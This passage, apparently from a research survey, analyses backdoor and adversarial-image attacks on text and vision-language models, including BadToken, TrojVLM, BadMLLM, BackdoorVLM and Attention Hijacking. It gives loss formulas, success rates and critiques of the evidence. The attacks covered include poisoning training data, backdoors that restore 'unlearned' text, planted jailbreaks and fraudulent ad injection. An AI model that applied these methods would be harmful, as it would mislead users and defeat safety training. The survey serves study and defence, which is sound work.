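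Newer models still hallucinate, and altered inputs can make them hallucinate more. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* added distracting backgrounds, degraded copies of the picture and misleading text to its test questions, which increased hallucination in current models. It also found that GPT-5.2 hallucinated more than GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.1, and Qwen3-VL-8B more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But these changes to the inputs are visible and don't optimise for sinks, so the results don't show whether this attack would work.

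Limited access to the original material may make the experiments harder to reproduce. Wang and colleagues release their code, which builds on OPERA's, only on request and for research, and they keep the altered images confidential to prevent misuse. The losses are simple enough to rebuild from the formulas, but anyone who does so has to guess σ, how the attention heads are handled and the unit of the step size.

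## Do backdoor triggers also work by capturing attention?

The sink attack uses a loss that explicitly rewards attention to one token. BadToken's losses mainly reward the words of the answer, but a model may still learn to attend strongly to a logo because that is an easy way to detect it. Researchers have repeatedly found attention heads that attend to the trigger in backdoored text models, and heatmaps of image models show a similar pattern. Such a trigger can look like a sink in an attention map. But the trigger gains attention through training on poisoned examples, and the information it passes on determines the output, so the two attacks probably don't share a mechanism.

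### Text models: a few heads attend to the trigger

The most detailed measurements come from BERT, a text model from 2018 that processes a whole sentence at once. In these experiments it classified film reviews as positive or negative, and a trigger such as the word "entirely" reversed its verdict. Lyu measured the average attention that tokens give to the trigger and to other words, and first published the results in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023):

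| Attention to | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, all heads | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Another word, all heads | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Trigger, top 1% of heads | 21.0% | 89.0% |
| Another word, top 1% of heads | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Averaged over all heads, the clean model attends to the trigger as it does to any other word, so the backdoor training must have made the trigger attract attention. Selecting the top 1% of heads, those with the most concentrated attention, raises the figure even in the clean model, so the 89% should be compared with 21%, not 4%. When the trigger is absent, attention in the backdoored model looks normal.

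Lyu also trained 900 BERT models on film reviews, half of them with a backdoor, and looked for heads in which many tokens give their highest attention to the same token. On ordinary reviews, most of these heads focused on typical sinks, such as full stops, commas or the markers at the start and end of the input. When Lyu inserted the trigger, at least one of these heads switched to it in 86% of the backdoored models, compared with 1% of the clean ones. The trigger therefore seems to take attention away from natural sinks.

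The heads that switched were mostly in the last three of BERT's twelve layers. Earlier work on other backdoored text models also found the effect in later layers. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), the classification token attended strongly to the trigger in layers 7 to 12, and in *Apple of Sodom* (2022) it did so in the last four layers. Neither paper found this in a clean model.

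Lyu switched these heads off to test whether they cause the wrong verdicts. Accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 percentage points across four datasets. On the film reviews, the backdoor had succeeded about 97% of the time, so a gain of 31 points left roughly two thirds of the verdicts wrong. The heads seem to explain only part of the backdoor. Lyu also doesn't report what happens after switching off the same number of other heads.

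Lyu found stronger causal evidence by forcing attention onto the trigger during training. For a triggered sentence of n tokens, the added loss is

$$L_{tal} = -\frac{1}{nH}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{(h)}_{i,t}$$

where t is the position of the trigger and H is the number of randomly chosen heads. Lyu tested this in a difficult setting, in which only 1% of the training sentences contained the trigger and all of them kept their correct labels. With a rare word as the trigger, the attack success rate rose from 21.8% to 100%, and accuracy on clean sentences stayed at about 91%.

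The gains were much smaller for triggers that don't consist of a single word. The success rate rose from 38.4% to 49.1% when the trigger was a writing style, and from 36.1% to 43.9% when it was a sentence structure. Attention to a single token makes some backdoors easier to learn, but others may work without it.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, similarly point out that triggers extending over a whole sentence spread attention over more tokens. They instead compared attention heads in three backdoored versions of Llama 2 and found that the heads' attention maps became unusually alike when a trigger was present. The 99th percentile of similarity between heads was 0.89 to 0.93 on clean inputs and 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered ones. One of the three backdoors used sentence structure as its trigger, so a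 backdoor can change attention without concentrating it on a single token.

### Does a trigger work better at a sink?

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, studied triggers near the start of the text, where language models tend to form sinks. Their attack targets unlearning, or training a model to forget certain material, such as copyrighted books. A malicious provider could release a model that passes the usual tests of forgetting but recalls the material when a prompt contains a trigger such as "current year: 2025".

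The attacker minimises

$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r \cup D_p)$$

Here D_f contains the passages to forget, and D_r contains the material to keep. D_p contains copies of some D_f passages, by default a tenth of them, with the trigger added. The loss ℓ_f rewards forgetting, and ℓ_r rewards keeping the original behaviour. The model therefore has to forget a passage without the trigger and remember the same passage with it.

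In the main test, Shang and colleagues used a text model with 7 billion parameters that had been trained on the Harry Potter books. One score measured verbatim recall of the text, and another measured knowledge of the story. Before unlearning, the model scored 99.7 on verbatim recall and 45.8 on knowledge. Ordinary unlearning reduced these scores to 0 and 23.9. The backdoored models scored as follows:

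| Position of the trigger | Verbatim, no trigger | Verbatim, with trigger | Knowledge, no trigger | Knowledge, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 70.6 | 29.0 | 47.7 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 2.5 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| End | 0.8 | 0.3 | 39.0 | 18.8 |

Only the trigger at the start restored the forgotten text. Replacing the phrase with "!!!!!" or "step-by-step" gave the same pattern for verbatim recall.

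Shang and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks among the first eight tokens. In a late layer of the backdoored model, a trigger at the start received far more attention than one in the middle. But the trigger at the start also received much more attention than it did in the original model, so training must have added to whatever advantage the position offered.

Since attention to a token with a tiny value vector has little effect, Shang and colleagues also controlled the length (norm) of the value vectors at the first eight positions, S, by adding a small multiple of

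$$\ell_{vn} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\big(\|v_i(x;\theta)\| - \|v_i(x;\theta_u)\|\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_p}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\big(\|v_i(x;\theta)\| - \|v_i(x;\theta_o)\|\big)^2$$

The first part keeps the norms close to those of a normally unlearned model, θ_u, when the trigger is absent, and the second keeps them close to those of the original model, θ_o, when it is present. With the trigger at the start, this raised verbatim recall from 70.6 to 90.7. Without the trigger, the knowledge score fell from 29.0 to 24.4, almost the level of ordinary unlearning. Triggers in the middle or at the end still did not work.

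Without this extra loss, backdoor training lengthened the value vectors at the start of triggered inputs. Shang and colleagues suggest that the longer vectors help carry the backdoor's signal. But recall improves when the extra loss pulls them back towards their original length, so the added length doesn't seem necessary.

Shang and colleagues then blocked all attention to the first eight tokens. Verbatim recall with the trigger fell from 90.7 to 0.1, and they conclude that sinks are a key mechanism of the attack. But the trigger starts at the second token, so this also hid most or all of it. Any backdoor would probably fail if the model couldn't attend to its trigger. Blocking only the opening marker, usually the strongest sink, would be a better test.

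The model also seems to have learned the trigger's exact position. Adding three tokens before the trigger reduced verbatim recall to 1.4, even though part of the trigger was still among the first eight tokens. Changing the wording to "today's year:2025" had little effect.

As a control, Shang and colleagues planted ordinary backdoors, with no unlearning, in Llama-2-7B-Chat. A trigger that made the model refuse requests succeeded 100% of the time at the start and in the middle of the input, and 98% at the end. A trigger that changed the sentiment of the model's answers worked every time in all three positions. They conclude that position matters specifically for unlearning, where the training works directly against the recall the attacker wants to preserve. BadToken involves no unlearning, so these results give little reason to expect it to work better with a trigger at an attention sink.

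### A trigger can take over without a sink

Wang and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, analysed a much simpler model mathematically. It has a single attention head and assigns an input of T tokens to one of two classes. The output is

$$f(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(\nu \cdot x_t), \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}(XWp)$$

where p is a learned token that acts as the query, W is the key-query matrix and ν turns each token into a vote for one class or the other. The sign of the sum decides the class.

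In each input, some tokens contain a fixed signal for the correct class plus noise, and the rest contain only noise. The attacker poisons a share β of the training inputs by replacing some of the noise tokens with a trigger and reversing the label, while leaving the signal in place. The trigger is α times as long as the signal.

A longer trigger has two advantages. Suppose the trigger and the correct signal would both have an attention score of 1 at normal length. At α = 4, the trigger's score is 4, which gives it about 20 times as much attention as the correct signal. Its vote is also four times as large, so overall it counts about 80 times as much. (The numbers are an illustration and ignore the noise.)

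Wang and Arora prove that the attack succeeds if the trigger is strong enough and the poisoned examples are few enough. After enough training, the model very probably classifies every training example as labelled, including the poisoned ones. Under further conditions on how training proceeds, it also classifies nearly all new clean inputs correctly and nearly all new triggered ones incorrectly. The conditions on the trigger and the poisoned examples hold, for example, if α grows in proportion to T, β shrinks in proportion to 1/T², and the numbers of trigger and signal tokens are similar.

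Their simulations show both limits. With α = 4 and 10% of the training data poisoned, the model classified all clean test inputs correctly and all triggered ones incorrectly. With α = 1, the backdoor had no effect on accuracy. With α = 4 but 40% poisoned data, the backdoor still worked, but accuracy on clean inputs fell to 69.1%, which would make the attack easy to notice.

This model is very different from BadToken's, which generates text and has many layers and heads. But the model here has no built-in attention sink, and token position plays no role, so a trigger can control the output without using an existing sink.

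### Image triggers and deeper layers

In *Under the Skin*, Wang and colleagues argue that once visual and text tokens share a vector space, the language model processes both in the same way, and a trigger's encoded meaning matters more than its position. This gives a theoretical reason why findings from text might carry over to images, but measurements on images are still needed to show where attention goes.

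Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, examined attention in LLaVA-1.5, one of the models that BadToken attacked. They recorded how the token that starts the answer distributes its attention over the 576 visual tokens. Attention covered the relevant parts of clean images, but when an image contained a trigger patch, attention shifted to the patch in certain layers.

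They quantified the concentration with entropy, which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated:

$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{576} a_t \log a_t$$

Perfectly even attention has an entropy of about 6.4. If one token receives half the attention and the others share the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 3.9. In some layers, clean and triggered pictures formed two separate groups by this measure. However, the measurement covers only the start of the answer, and BadToken may change a word much later.

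In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, two models that control robots from camera images and instructions. When a trigger such as a red bottle cap or a checkerboard was in view, the robot performed a dangerous movement, such as hitting a table. In the shallow layers of the vision encoder, attention maps looked much the same with and without the trigger, but in deeper layers, attention moved from the object the robot was supposed to handle to the trigger. The paper shows this shift in heatmaps but does not measure it numerically across many images.

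They also found that the trigger's visual tokens formed a compact cluster just outside the range of normal ones. Their removal method, Bera, uses both observations and leaves the robot's model unchanged. It first compares the final-layer vector b of each visual token with vectors from successful clean runs:

$$s = (b-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(b-\mu)$$

where μ is the clean average and Σ describes how clean vectors normally vary. A high value marks a token as unusual. Bera then looks at the middle and deeper layers, groups the tokens by the attention they receive and selects the group with the most. It masks only tokens that are both unusual and in a high-attention group. A decoder fills in the masked parts from the rest of the picture, and the robot acts on the repaired image.

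The main test used a checkerboard covering 10% of the view and 30 trials per task. Across four tasks and both models, Bera reduced the attack success rate from 90–97% to 3–13%. On clean images, it reduced the number of successful trials by at most one in 30. With so few trials, an observed attack rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 21%, still far below the original rates. Stopping the dangerous movement didn't always restore the correct one. With the trigger in view, DexGraspVLA completed the intended task in an average of 74% of trials when using Bera, compared with 34% when using the best competing method.

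Attention contributed less to this success than the search for unusual vectors did. Li and colleagues scored the method by averaging the success rate on clean images and the percentage of triggered trials in which the attack failed. On DexGraspVLA, the complete method scored 87.5, compared with 78.8 without the attention step and 57.5 without the search for unusual vectors. Because Bera removes the trigger from the picture, it should also stop a backdoor that doesn't work by capturing attention.

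### Trained triggers and visual sinks

One way to distinguish a trained trigger from a natural sink is to show the same input to a clean model. A natural sink will still attract attention, whereas the clean model should treat a trigger that gained its attention through backdoor training like any other pattern. Lyu's comparison shows this for words. For images, both models would have to see the same logo in the same pictures, because a conspicuous logo may attract some attention even without a backdoor.

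Natural visual sinks and backdoor triggers also affect the answer differently. Hiding the sinks hardly changed the answers in Kang and colleagues' experiments, but a backdoor depends on the information in its trigger. The attack in *Mirage in the Eyes* doesn't train the model to link a pattern to a particular false word, which may explain why the attacker can't choose which errors the model makes.

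An attacker could still try placing an image trigger at a visual sink, but none of the studies discussed here did this. Li and colleagues placed their triggers at random locations, and BadToken's default logo sits in the lower right corner, where it may cover a sink in some pictures by chance.

Researchers could test this idea by finding a clean model's visual sinks in each picture, then training one backdoor with the trigger on a sink and another with the trigger on a similar background patch. They would have to check that the first patch is still a sink with the trigger on it, because pasting a logo over a patch changes the features that may have made it a sink. Even if it is, a natural sink often has a small value vector, so training would also have to make the trigger's value vector carry a useful signal.

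## Which other backdoors are activated by images?

The attacker in BadToken controls the whole training process, uses a logo as the trigger and changes a few words of the model's answer. Other attackers have less control: some can only add examples to a dataset or publish a vision encoder, and one never modifies the model. The trigger can be a faint pattern over the whole picture or an object that the answer mentions. The model may then produce a fixed sentence, an advertisement, or a description in which two people have swapped roles.

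### Poisoned training examples

Writing examples for instruction training takes a lot of work, so developers often use outside datasets. *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who knows the model's vision encoder and adds a few poisoned examples to such a dataset.

The attack targeted OpenFlamingo, an open model in which the image encoder and language model stay frozen while the modules between them are trained. An ordinary patch is a poor trigger because the frozen encoder computes nearly the same features with and without it, so the trained modules would have to learn different answers for almost identical inputs.

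Liang and colleagues therefore computed a trigger that changes the features as much as possible. Let E be the image encoder, T the matching text encoder, x̂ the picture x with the trigger, and y the picture's correct text. They minimised

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i}\big[\cos(E(\hat x_i), E(x_i)) + \cos(E(\hat x_i), T(y_i))\big] \; - \; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(E(\hat x_i), E(\hat x_{i+1}))$$

The α term pushes a triggered picture away from its original and from the correct text. The β term draws all triggered pictures together into one cluster, so the trainable modules only have to learn to give the attacker's answer for anything in that cluster. For attackers who don't know the encoder, Liang and colleagues added a text trigger, a short string built one character at a time to change the instruction's vector as much as possible. They report that attackers with access to the encoder reach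 99.82% success with only 116 poisoned examples.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *MTAttack*, extended this idea to as many as four triggers in one model, each with its own target text. Triggers designed separately can end up in the same cluster, and the model then confuses their targets. MTAttack avoids this by computing all the triggers together. Each trigger δ_i is a faint pattern over the whole picture, and each has a learned anchor point p_i in the encoder's feature space, with p_0 for clean pictures. One loss rewards a triggered picture for resembling its own anchor more than the others:

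$$L_{PSP} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\cos(E(x+\delta_i),\, p_i)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{N} e^{\cos(E(x+\delta_i),\, p_k)}}$$

A second loss adds the squared distance between each triggered picture and its anchor. Neither loss uses the target texts, so the features of a triggered picture only have to be distinct and don't have to resemble what the model will describe. An attacker can therefore reuse the same patterns for new targets. On Qwen2.5-VL, patterns first used for descriptions of people also worked for road signs, harmful behaviour and website links, with success rates of 94.6% to 96.8% for four targets.

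On LLaVA-1.5, MTAttack with four targets succeeded on 98.1% of images from one dataset and 99.4% from another. A simpler method, blending a different picture into the image for each target, reached 92.4% and 93.7%, only 5.7 points lower on each dataset. The gap was much wider on Qwen2.5-VL, where MTAttack reached 95.6% and 98.5% and none of the five other methods exceeded 45.5%.

Some of those other methods failed in odd ways, however. VL-Trojan's trigger with a single target succeeded on 4.0% of images from the first dataset and 99.5% from the second. With two targets, a wave pattern produced the right target on 49.0% of images and the wrong one on 49.9%. Its quality score for clean captions dropped to 2.5, compared with 81.2 for MTAttack, probably because the model had learned to give one of the attacker's texts for every image. Different training settings might have made the comparison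 closer. The claim that MTAttack is the first multi-target attack on these models is also doubtful, since Yuan and colleagues had already put three word substitutions into one model, each with its own trigger.

Shadowcast, an attack from 2024, avoids the mismatch between picture and response that could reveal poisoned training data to a person checking it. In the version that *BackdoorVLM* tested, the attacker slightly alters pictures of bananas until the encoder's features for them resemble those of cars. To a person, picture and text still agree, but the model learns to connect the features of cars with the word "banana". The attacker needs no trigger later. The attack never worked in this test, on either LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2.5-VL. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the failure to the choice of words. Shadowcast's designers meant it for similar concepts.

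### A poisoned vision encoder

Many developers use a public encoder such as CLIP without retraining it, so an attacker who publishes a poisoned encoder could affect several models at once. BadEncoder introduced this kind of attack in 2022 for encoders trained without labels. It makes the encoder represent images containing a trigger much like a chosen reference image.

Its successor for vision-language models is BadVision (2025), which also trains only the encoder. *BackdoorVLM* re-ran it on LLaVA-1.5 with the Mona Lisa as the reference image. The model answered as if it were shown the Mona Lisa for 52.7% of triggered images and for no clean ones. Ordinary training on poisoned examples, also limited to the encoder, reached 85.6%, but it uses the language model's answers as feedback, while BadVision works without the language model.

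BadVision was less reliable but barely lowered the model's test scores. The score on questions about images fell from 76.7 to 76.5, and the caption score fell from 106.1 to 105.4, so a developer who compared the encoders from before and after the attack on standard tests would see almost no difference.

The encoder can also carry a backdoor that swaps one word for another. When the researchers trained only the encoder on altered answers, LLaVA-1.5 wrote "banana" for "car" on 41.4% of triggered images and 3.0% of clean ones. The same training reached 99.8% when the target was a fixed refusal. The encoder can easily signal that a trigger is present, but the word swap also depends on what else the image shows.

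### Fixed text inside a normal answer

Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) designed *TrojVLM* to make a model insert a fixed text into an otherwise correct description of a picture containing the trigger, a small pattern of, for example, 20 by 20 pixels. For the text, they tried the word "banana", a boastful sentence and a website address. They mainly attacked BLIP-2, training only its adaptor, the module between the encoder and the language model.

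The altered training answers contain the fixed text at random places, where it interrupts the sentence. Lyu and colleagues found that ordinary training on them could damage the rest of the answer. The model sometimes repeated the inserted text or wrote nonsense such as "eating a spoon". They therefore added a loss that compares word vectors:

$$L_{SP} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\bar e_i, e_i)$$

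Here e_i is the vector of the correct token and ē_i is the vector the model predicts. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so a near-synonym gets no more credit than an unrelated word. The added loss gives some credit for a word with a similar vector, which should help keep the answer on topic. The formula applies to both clean and poisoned examples.

Lyu and colleagues judge the quality of a triggered answer by removing the inserted text and comparing the rest with reference answers. This is a sensible test of whether the model still describes the picture, but it doesn't measure how suspicious the complete answer would look to a user, who sees "banana" in the middle of an unrelated sentence.

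TrojVLM's attacker has all the training data. VLOOD, from *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024), drops this assumption and plants the same kind of behaviour with data from another source, for example 3,000 image–text pairs. Training on unfamiliar data could change the model's normal answers, so one part of VLOOD preserves its behaviour on clean images and another keeps triggered answers consistent with the picture. The balance between clean and poisoned examples changes during training. (Lyu's later dissertation credits both attacks with not needing the original data, but the TrojVLM paper assumes full access to it.)

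Later attacks also work across datasets. On LLaVA-1.5, MTAttack computed and planted four triggers using one set of photographs, and the triggers succeeded on 99.3% of images from another set. But both sets show everyday scenes, so the result is little evidence of whether the triggers would work on a model later used to read X-rays.

### Changes that depend on the picture

Users may notice a fixed text when it recurs, and it can also betray itself statistically, as Zhang and colleagues found. Because the same words appear in many training answers, the model memorises them and becomes extremely confident whenever it writes them. They measured this confidence with

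$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i \in K}\log p_i\Big)$$

where K contains the k tokens of the answer that the model found most predictable. Suppose k is 5. If each of the five has a probability of 0.9, the result is about 1.69. If the model has memorised them and gives each 0.999, the result is about 1.005. In their tests this number clearly separated triggered from clean answers for VLOOD and for MABA, an attack that replaces the whole answer.

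TokenSwap, Zhang and colleagues' own attack, has no fixed text. It exchanges the subject and object of the sentence, so a woman petting kangaroos becomes kangaroos petting a woman. The words come from the correct description and differ from picture to picture, and the model doesn't become unusually confident about them. BadToken falls between the fixed-text attacks and TokenSwap. The phrases it adds are fixed, and Zhang and colleagues group it with the insertion attacks, but they don't plot its results. A single swapped word such as "cat" may be much harder to detect from the model's confidence than a whole memorised sentence.

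Methods designed for fixed text don't necessarily carry over to such changes. Zhang and colleagues trained BLIP-2 on the same swapped captions with several earlier methods:

| Method | Swaps on triggered images |
|---|---|
| VL-Trojan | 0% |
| VLOOD | 0% |
| MABA | 79.7% |
| TrojVLM | 80.5% |
| Ordinary training, patch | 81.3% |
| Ordinary training, blended noise | 82.0% |
| TokenSwap | 91.4% |

Nearly all these rates are multiples of 1/128, so the test probably used 128 images. TokenSwap's lead over ordinary training with blended noise would then be about 12 images. The training data seems to matter more than the special loss, at least on this model. TokenSwap's advantage was larger when the training and test photographs came from different datasets. Its success rate fell only to 88.3%, while the rate for ordinary training with a patch fell to 54.7%.

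Zhang and colleagues also show captions with changes that weren't in the training data, such as swapped multi-word phrases and reversed spatial relations. These are selected examples without a count, so they don't show how often this happens.

As with BadToken's swap of red and green, the error is most dangerous when the sentence stays plausible. If an image shows a man attacking a woman, a caption that reverses their roles could mislead a content moderator.

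### A backdoor without an added trigger

Every attack described so far except Shadowcast requires someone to put a special pattern in the picture. Yin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that users usually supply their own photographs and questions, so an attacker may be unable to add one. In their attack, BadMLLM, the backdoor activates when the model's answer discusses a chosen object in the picture.

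For example, a user uploads a photograph of cows beside a road with parked cars. If the user asks which animals are there, the model answers normally. If the user asks what else is visible, the model mentions "BMW cars" and adds an advertising slogan with a link to a fraudulent website. With w for the words of the normal answer, S for the brand, w_j for the chosen object and P for the slogan, the altered answer is

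$$[w_1, \dots, S, w_j, \dots, w_k, P, w_{k+1}, \dots]$$

where w_k is the last word of the sentence that mentions the object.

The attacker here publishes a fine-tuned model. Yin and colleagues used GPT-4V to write conversations about 400 pictures for each object, such as a car, then had it alter the answers that mention the object. For most pictures the data also contain an answer about something else, so the model has to learn that the object's presence in the picture isn't enough to trigger an altered answer.

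The slogan is hard to learn because it has little to do with the sentence before it. Yin and colleagues therefore reward attention from w_k, just before the slogan, to the brand and object words:

$$L_{reg} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{c} A^{(l)}_{h,c}$$

Here A is the attention weight in layer l and head h on word c, and τ is a constant. Pushing attention towards the activating words made the backdoor easier to learn, as in Lyu's experiments with text models. On LLaVA-7B with cars and the fraudulent link, the slogan appeared in 96.9% of answers that mentioned cars, and all other answers stayed clean. With ordinary training on the same data, the slogan appeared in 81.8% of answers that mentioned cars, and 86.7% of other answers stayed clean. With five times as many pictures, ordinary training reached only 94.4% and 95.4%.

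The attack also made LLaVA-Med, a medical model, advertise a drug when the conversation was about pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The success rates were 98% and 100%.

BadMLLM resembles token substitution without the logo, since both depend on a word that the normal answer would contain. An attacker can reach people easily because everyone who asks about a car activates the backdoor. As with BadToken's speed-limit sign, a common object also makes the backdoor easier to discover, while a rarer one would reach fewer victims.

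In a small check by human evaluators, the backdoored models described cars at least as accurately as the clean ones. MiniGPT4-13B invented or misdescribed cars in 22% of 50 answers before the attack and in none afterwards, probably because the backdoored model was trained on answers by GPT-4V. A buyer might even see the backdoored model as an improvement.

### When the picture prepares the attack and text activates it

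AnyDoor (2024) behaves like a backdoor but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker computes a single perturbation that works across a collection of pictures and questions, then adds it to every picture the model receives. The perturbation is meant to make the model give the attacker's answer when the instruction contains a trigger text, and answer normally otherwise.

The perturbation therefore plants the backdoor, as training does in BadToken, and a phrase in the instruction triggers it, as the logo does in BadToken. An attacker can prepare the images in advance and cause the harm later. However, the attacker must control part of the text as well as the pixels, for example by running the software that forwards both to the model.

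*BackdoorVLM* treats attacks like AnyDoor as closer to adversarial images than to backdoors. That seems right for defence, since a clean copy of the model would be just as vulnerable, and an unaltered image would be safe even with the trigger text. AnyDoor's perturbation is computed for one fixed answer, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't adapt it to TokenSwap, where the answers change.

The table compares what each attacker needs:

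| Attack | What the attacker controls | What activates it | What the model says |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan | Some training examples | Computed image pattern, text string or both | The attacker's text |
| MTAttack | Some training examples | One of up to four faint patterns | The text that belongs to that pattern |
| Shadowcast | Some training examples | Any picture of the chosen object | The name of another object |
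| BadVision | The vision encoder | Pattern in the image | A description of a different picture |
| TrojVLM | Training and its data | Small patch | A normal answer with fixed text inside |
| VLOOD | Training, with other data | Pattern in the image | A normal answer with fixed text inside |
| TokenSwap | Training and its data | Patch or blended pattern | The right objects in the wrong roles |
| BadMLLM | The published weights | The answer mentions a chosen object | A normal answer with an advertisement |
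| AnyDoor | Pictures and part of the instruction | Trigger text with an altered picture | The attacker's text |

### BackdoorVLM as a common test

The success rates above come from different models, datasets and definitions of success. *BackdoorVLM* is the main attempt to compare attacks under the same conditions. It covers 12 data-poisoning methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, of which three use text triggers, five use image triggers and four use both. Training uses about 20,000 clean examples plus either 200 poisoned ones (about 1%) or 1,000 (about 5%), and the vision encoder stays frozen in the main tests.

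The benchmark covers five kinds of behaviour. In targeted refusal, the model declines every request with a fixed sentence. In malicious injection, it ends a normal answer with a fixed sentence. A jailbreak makes the model follow harmful instructions that it would otherwise refuse. Concept substitution replaces "car" with "banana", and perceptual hijack makes the model answer as if it saw the Mona Lisa.

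These are the success rates at 1% poisoning for a single trigger word, a small patch of noise and a cartoon blended faintly into the whole picture. The first number in each cell is for LLaVA-1.5 and the second for Qwen2.5-VL:

| Behaviour | Trigger word | Small patch | Blended cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100% / 99.9% | 0% / 5.2% | 97.3% / 64.3% |
| Malicious injection | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 93.5% / 29.9% |
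| Jailbreak | 99.7% / 100% | 32.3% / 37.2% | 95.4% / 69.0% |
| Concept substitution | 73.0% / 77.5% | 17.1% / 19.9% | 70.2% / 36.3% |
| Perceptual hijack | 98.4% / 99.0% | 0.6% / 3.0% | 93.8% / 72.2% |

With the patch, the modified LLaVA-1.5 followed harmful instructions in 32.3% of cases, compared with 26.1% without it. The original model followed them in 35.6% of cases, so the 32.3% isn't evidence of a backdoor.

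*BackdoorVLM* concludes that text triggers are much more reliable than image triggers. This is true of the small patch, but the blended cartoon came close to the trigger word on LLaVA-1.5. Replacing the entire picture with a particular image worked in 98.9% to 99.9% of cases on that model, in the three categories where this makes sense. The size of the visual change therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the trigger is text or image. Raising the share of poisoned examples to 5% made the patch reliable on LLaVA-1.5 for refusals (99.0%) and jailbreaks (99.7%) too.

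When the poisoned examples contained both a trigger word and a patch, the models mostly ignored the patch. On LLaVA-1.5, the word alone always caused refusals and the patch alone never did. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to a general preference for language. But the two triggers always appeared together in training, so the model could fit every example by learning only the easier trigger.

The researchers then added examples with just one of the triggers and a normal answer. With VL-Trojan's computed patch and text string, LLaVA-1.5 learned to require both triggers. It now refused in 98.8% of cases with both, 9.3% with the text alone and none with the patch alone. With a random noise patch and an ordinary trigger word, it still refused in 79.1% of cases with the word alone. This supports Liang and colleagues' idea that a computed patch is easier to learn when the encoder is frozen, although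 their patch also stayed in one corner while the noise patch moved around.

For an attacker who controls only the picture, the relevant results are those in the patch and cartoon columns, not the strong ones for text.

The backdoors themselves seem to do little harm to the models' performance. After fine-tuning, both models scored about 1.5 points lower on questions about images, whether the backdoor worked or failed, so the drop probably comes from the additional training. The caption scores are not good evidence either way. On Qwen2.5-VL they rose from 37.6 to about 138, and the researchers warn that such scores change when a model adopts a different style of answer.

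*BackdoorVLM* covers word-level changes. Concept substitution corresponds to token substitution, and malicious injection to token addition at the end of an answer. Substitution was the hardest behaviour to plant with a trigger word, but that result is based on one odd pair of words, "car" and "banana". Replacing "car" with "truck" might be easier to learn and would certainly be harder for a user to notice. The success rate measures only whether "banana" replaces "car", not whether the rest of the answer stays the same. Every question used to measure success is about the source object, a gap the benchmark shares with Yuan and colleagues' tests.

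## Which other altered images attack a model that has not been tampered with?

An attacker who can't change a model's weights can still optimise an image to produce a particular answer, a change in the image's features, a pattern of attention or a longer answer. Many of these attacks combine several objectives, and most optimise for the attacker's intended result more directly than the sink attack does.

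### One answer to every question

The most direct method is to pick a sentence y and change the pixels until the model is likely to write it:

$$L_{text} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ x_{adv},\ \text{question})$$

This is the ordinary training objective applied to the pixels, and it requires white-box access. (Altered images can also make models comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse.)

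An image computed this way is fitted to one question, but an attacker who posts a picture online doesn't know what users will ask about it. *Attention Hijacking* measures how much this matters, with a budget of 16/255 and five target sentences, such as "Hello, Good morning." The attack counted as successful only if the whole answer matched the target character for character. The unrelated questions came from other pictures:

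| Model | Standard attack, same question | Standard attack, unrelated question | Attention Hijacking, same question | Attention Hijacking, unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 23.8% | 98.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% | 3.5% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 1.6% | 88.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4% | 29.6% | 98.0% | 64.5% |

The idea came from watching the standard attack on InternVL-2.5. As the attack progressed, some heads in the middle layers attended more to the image and less to the question. With a new question, this pattern persisted when the attack still worked and broke down when it failed. The researchers therefore added a loss that enforces the pattern:

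$$L_{AR} = \sum_{\text{heads}}\ \sum_{y} \max\left(0,\ r - \frac{\bar a_{\text{image}\to y}}{\bar a_{\text{text}\to y} + \tau}\right)^2$$

Here the two averages are the attention that answer token y gives to each visual token and to each text token, r is 1.5, and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio of 1.5 is per token, and LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens, so with 20 text tokens the image as a whole would receive about 43 times as much attention as the text.

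On InternVL-2.5, with a short refusal as the target, removing the attention loss reduced success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%, while success on the original question stayed at 100%. The model therefore gives the refusal without this loss, but the loss keeps the refusal from depending on the question. The form of the loss also matters, since one that pushed attention evenly onto all visual tokens reached only 20.0% on unrelated questions. In the same setting, the full attack still succeeded on 73.6% of unrelated questions with a budget of 4/255.

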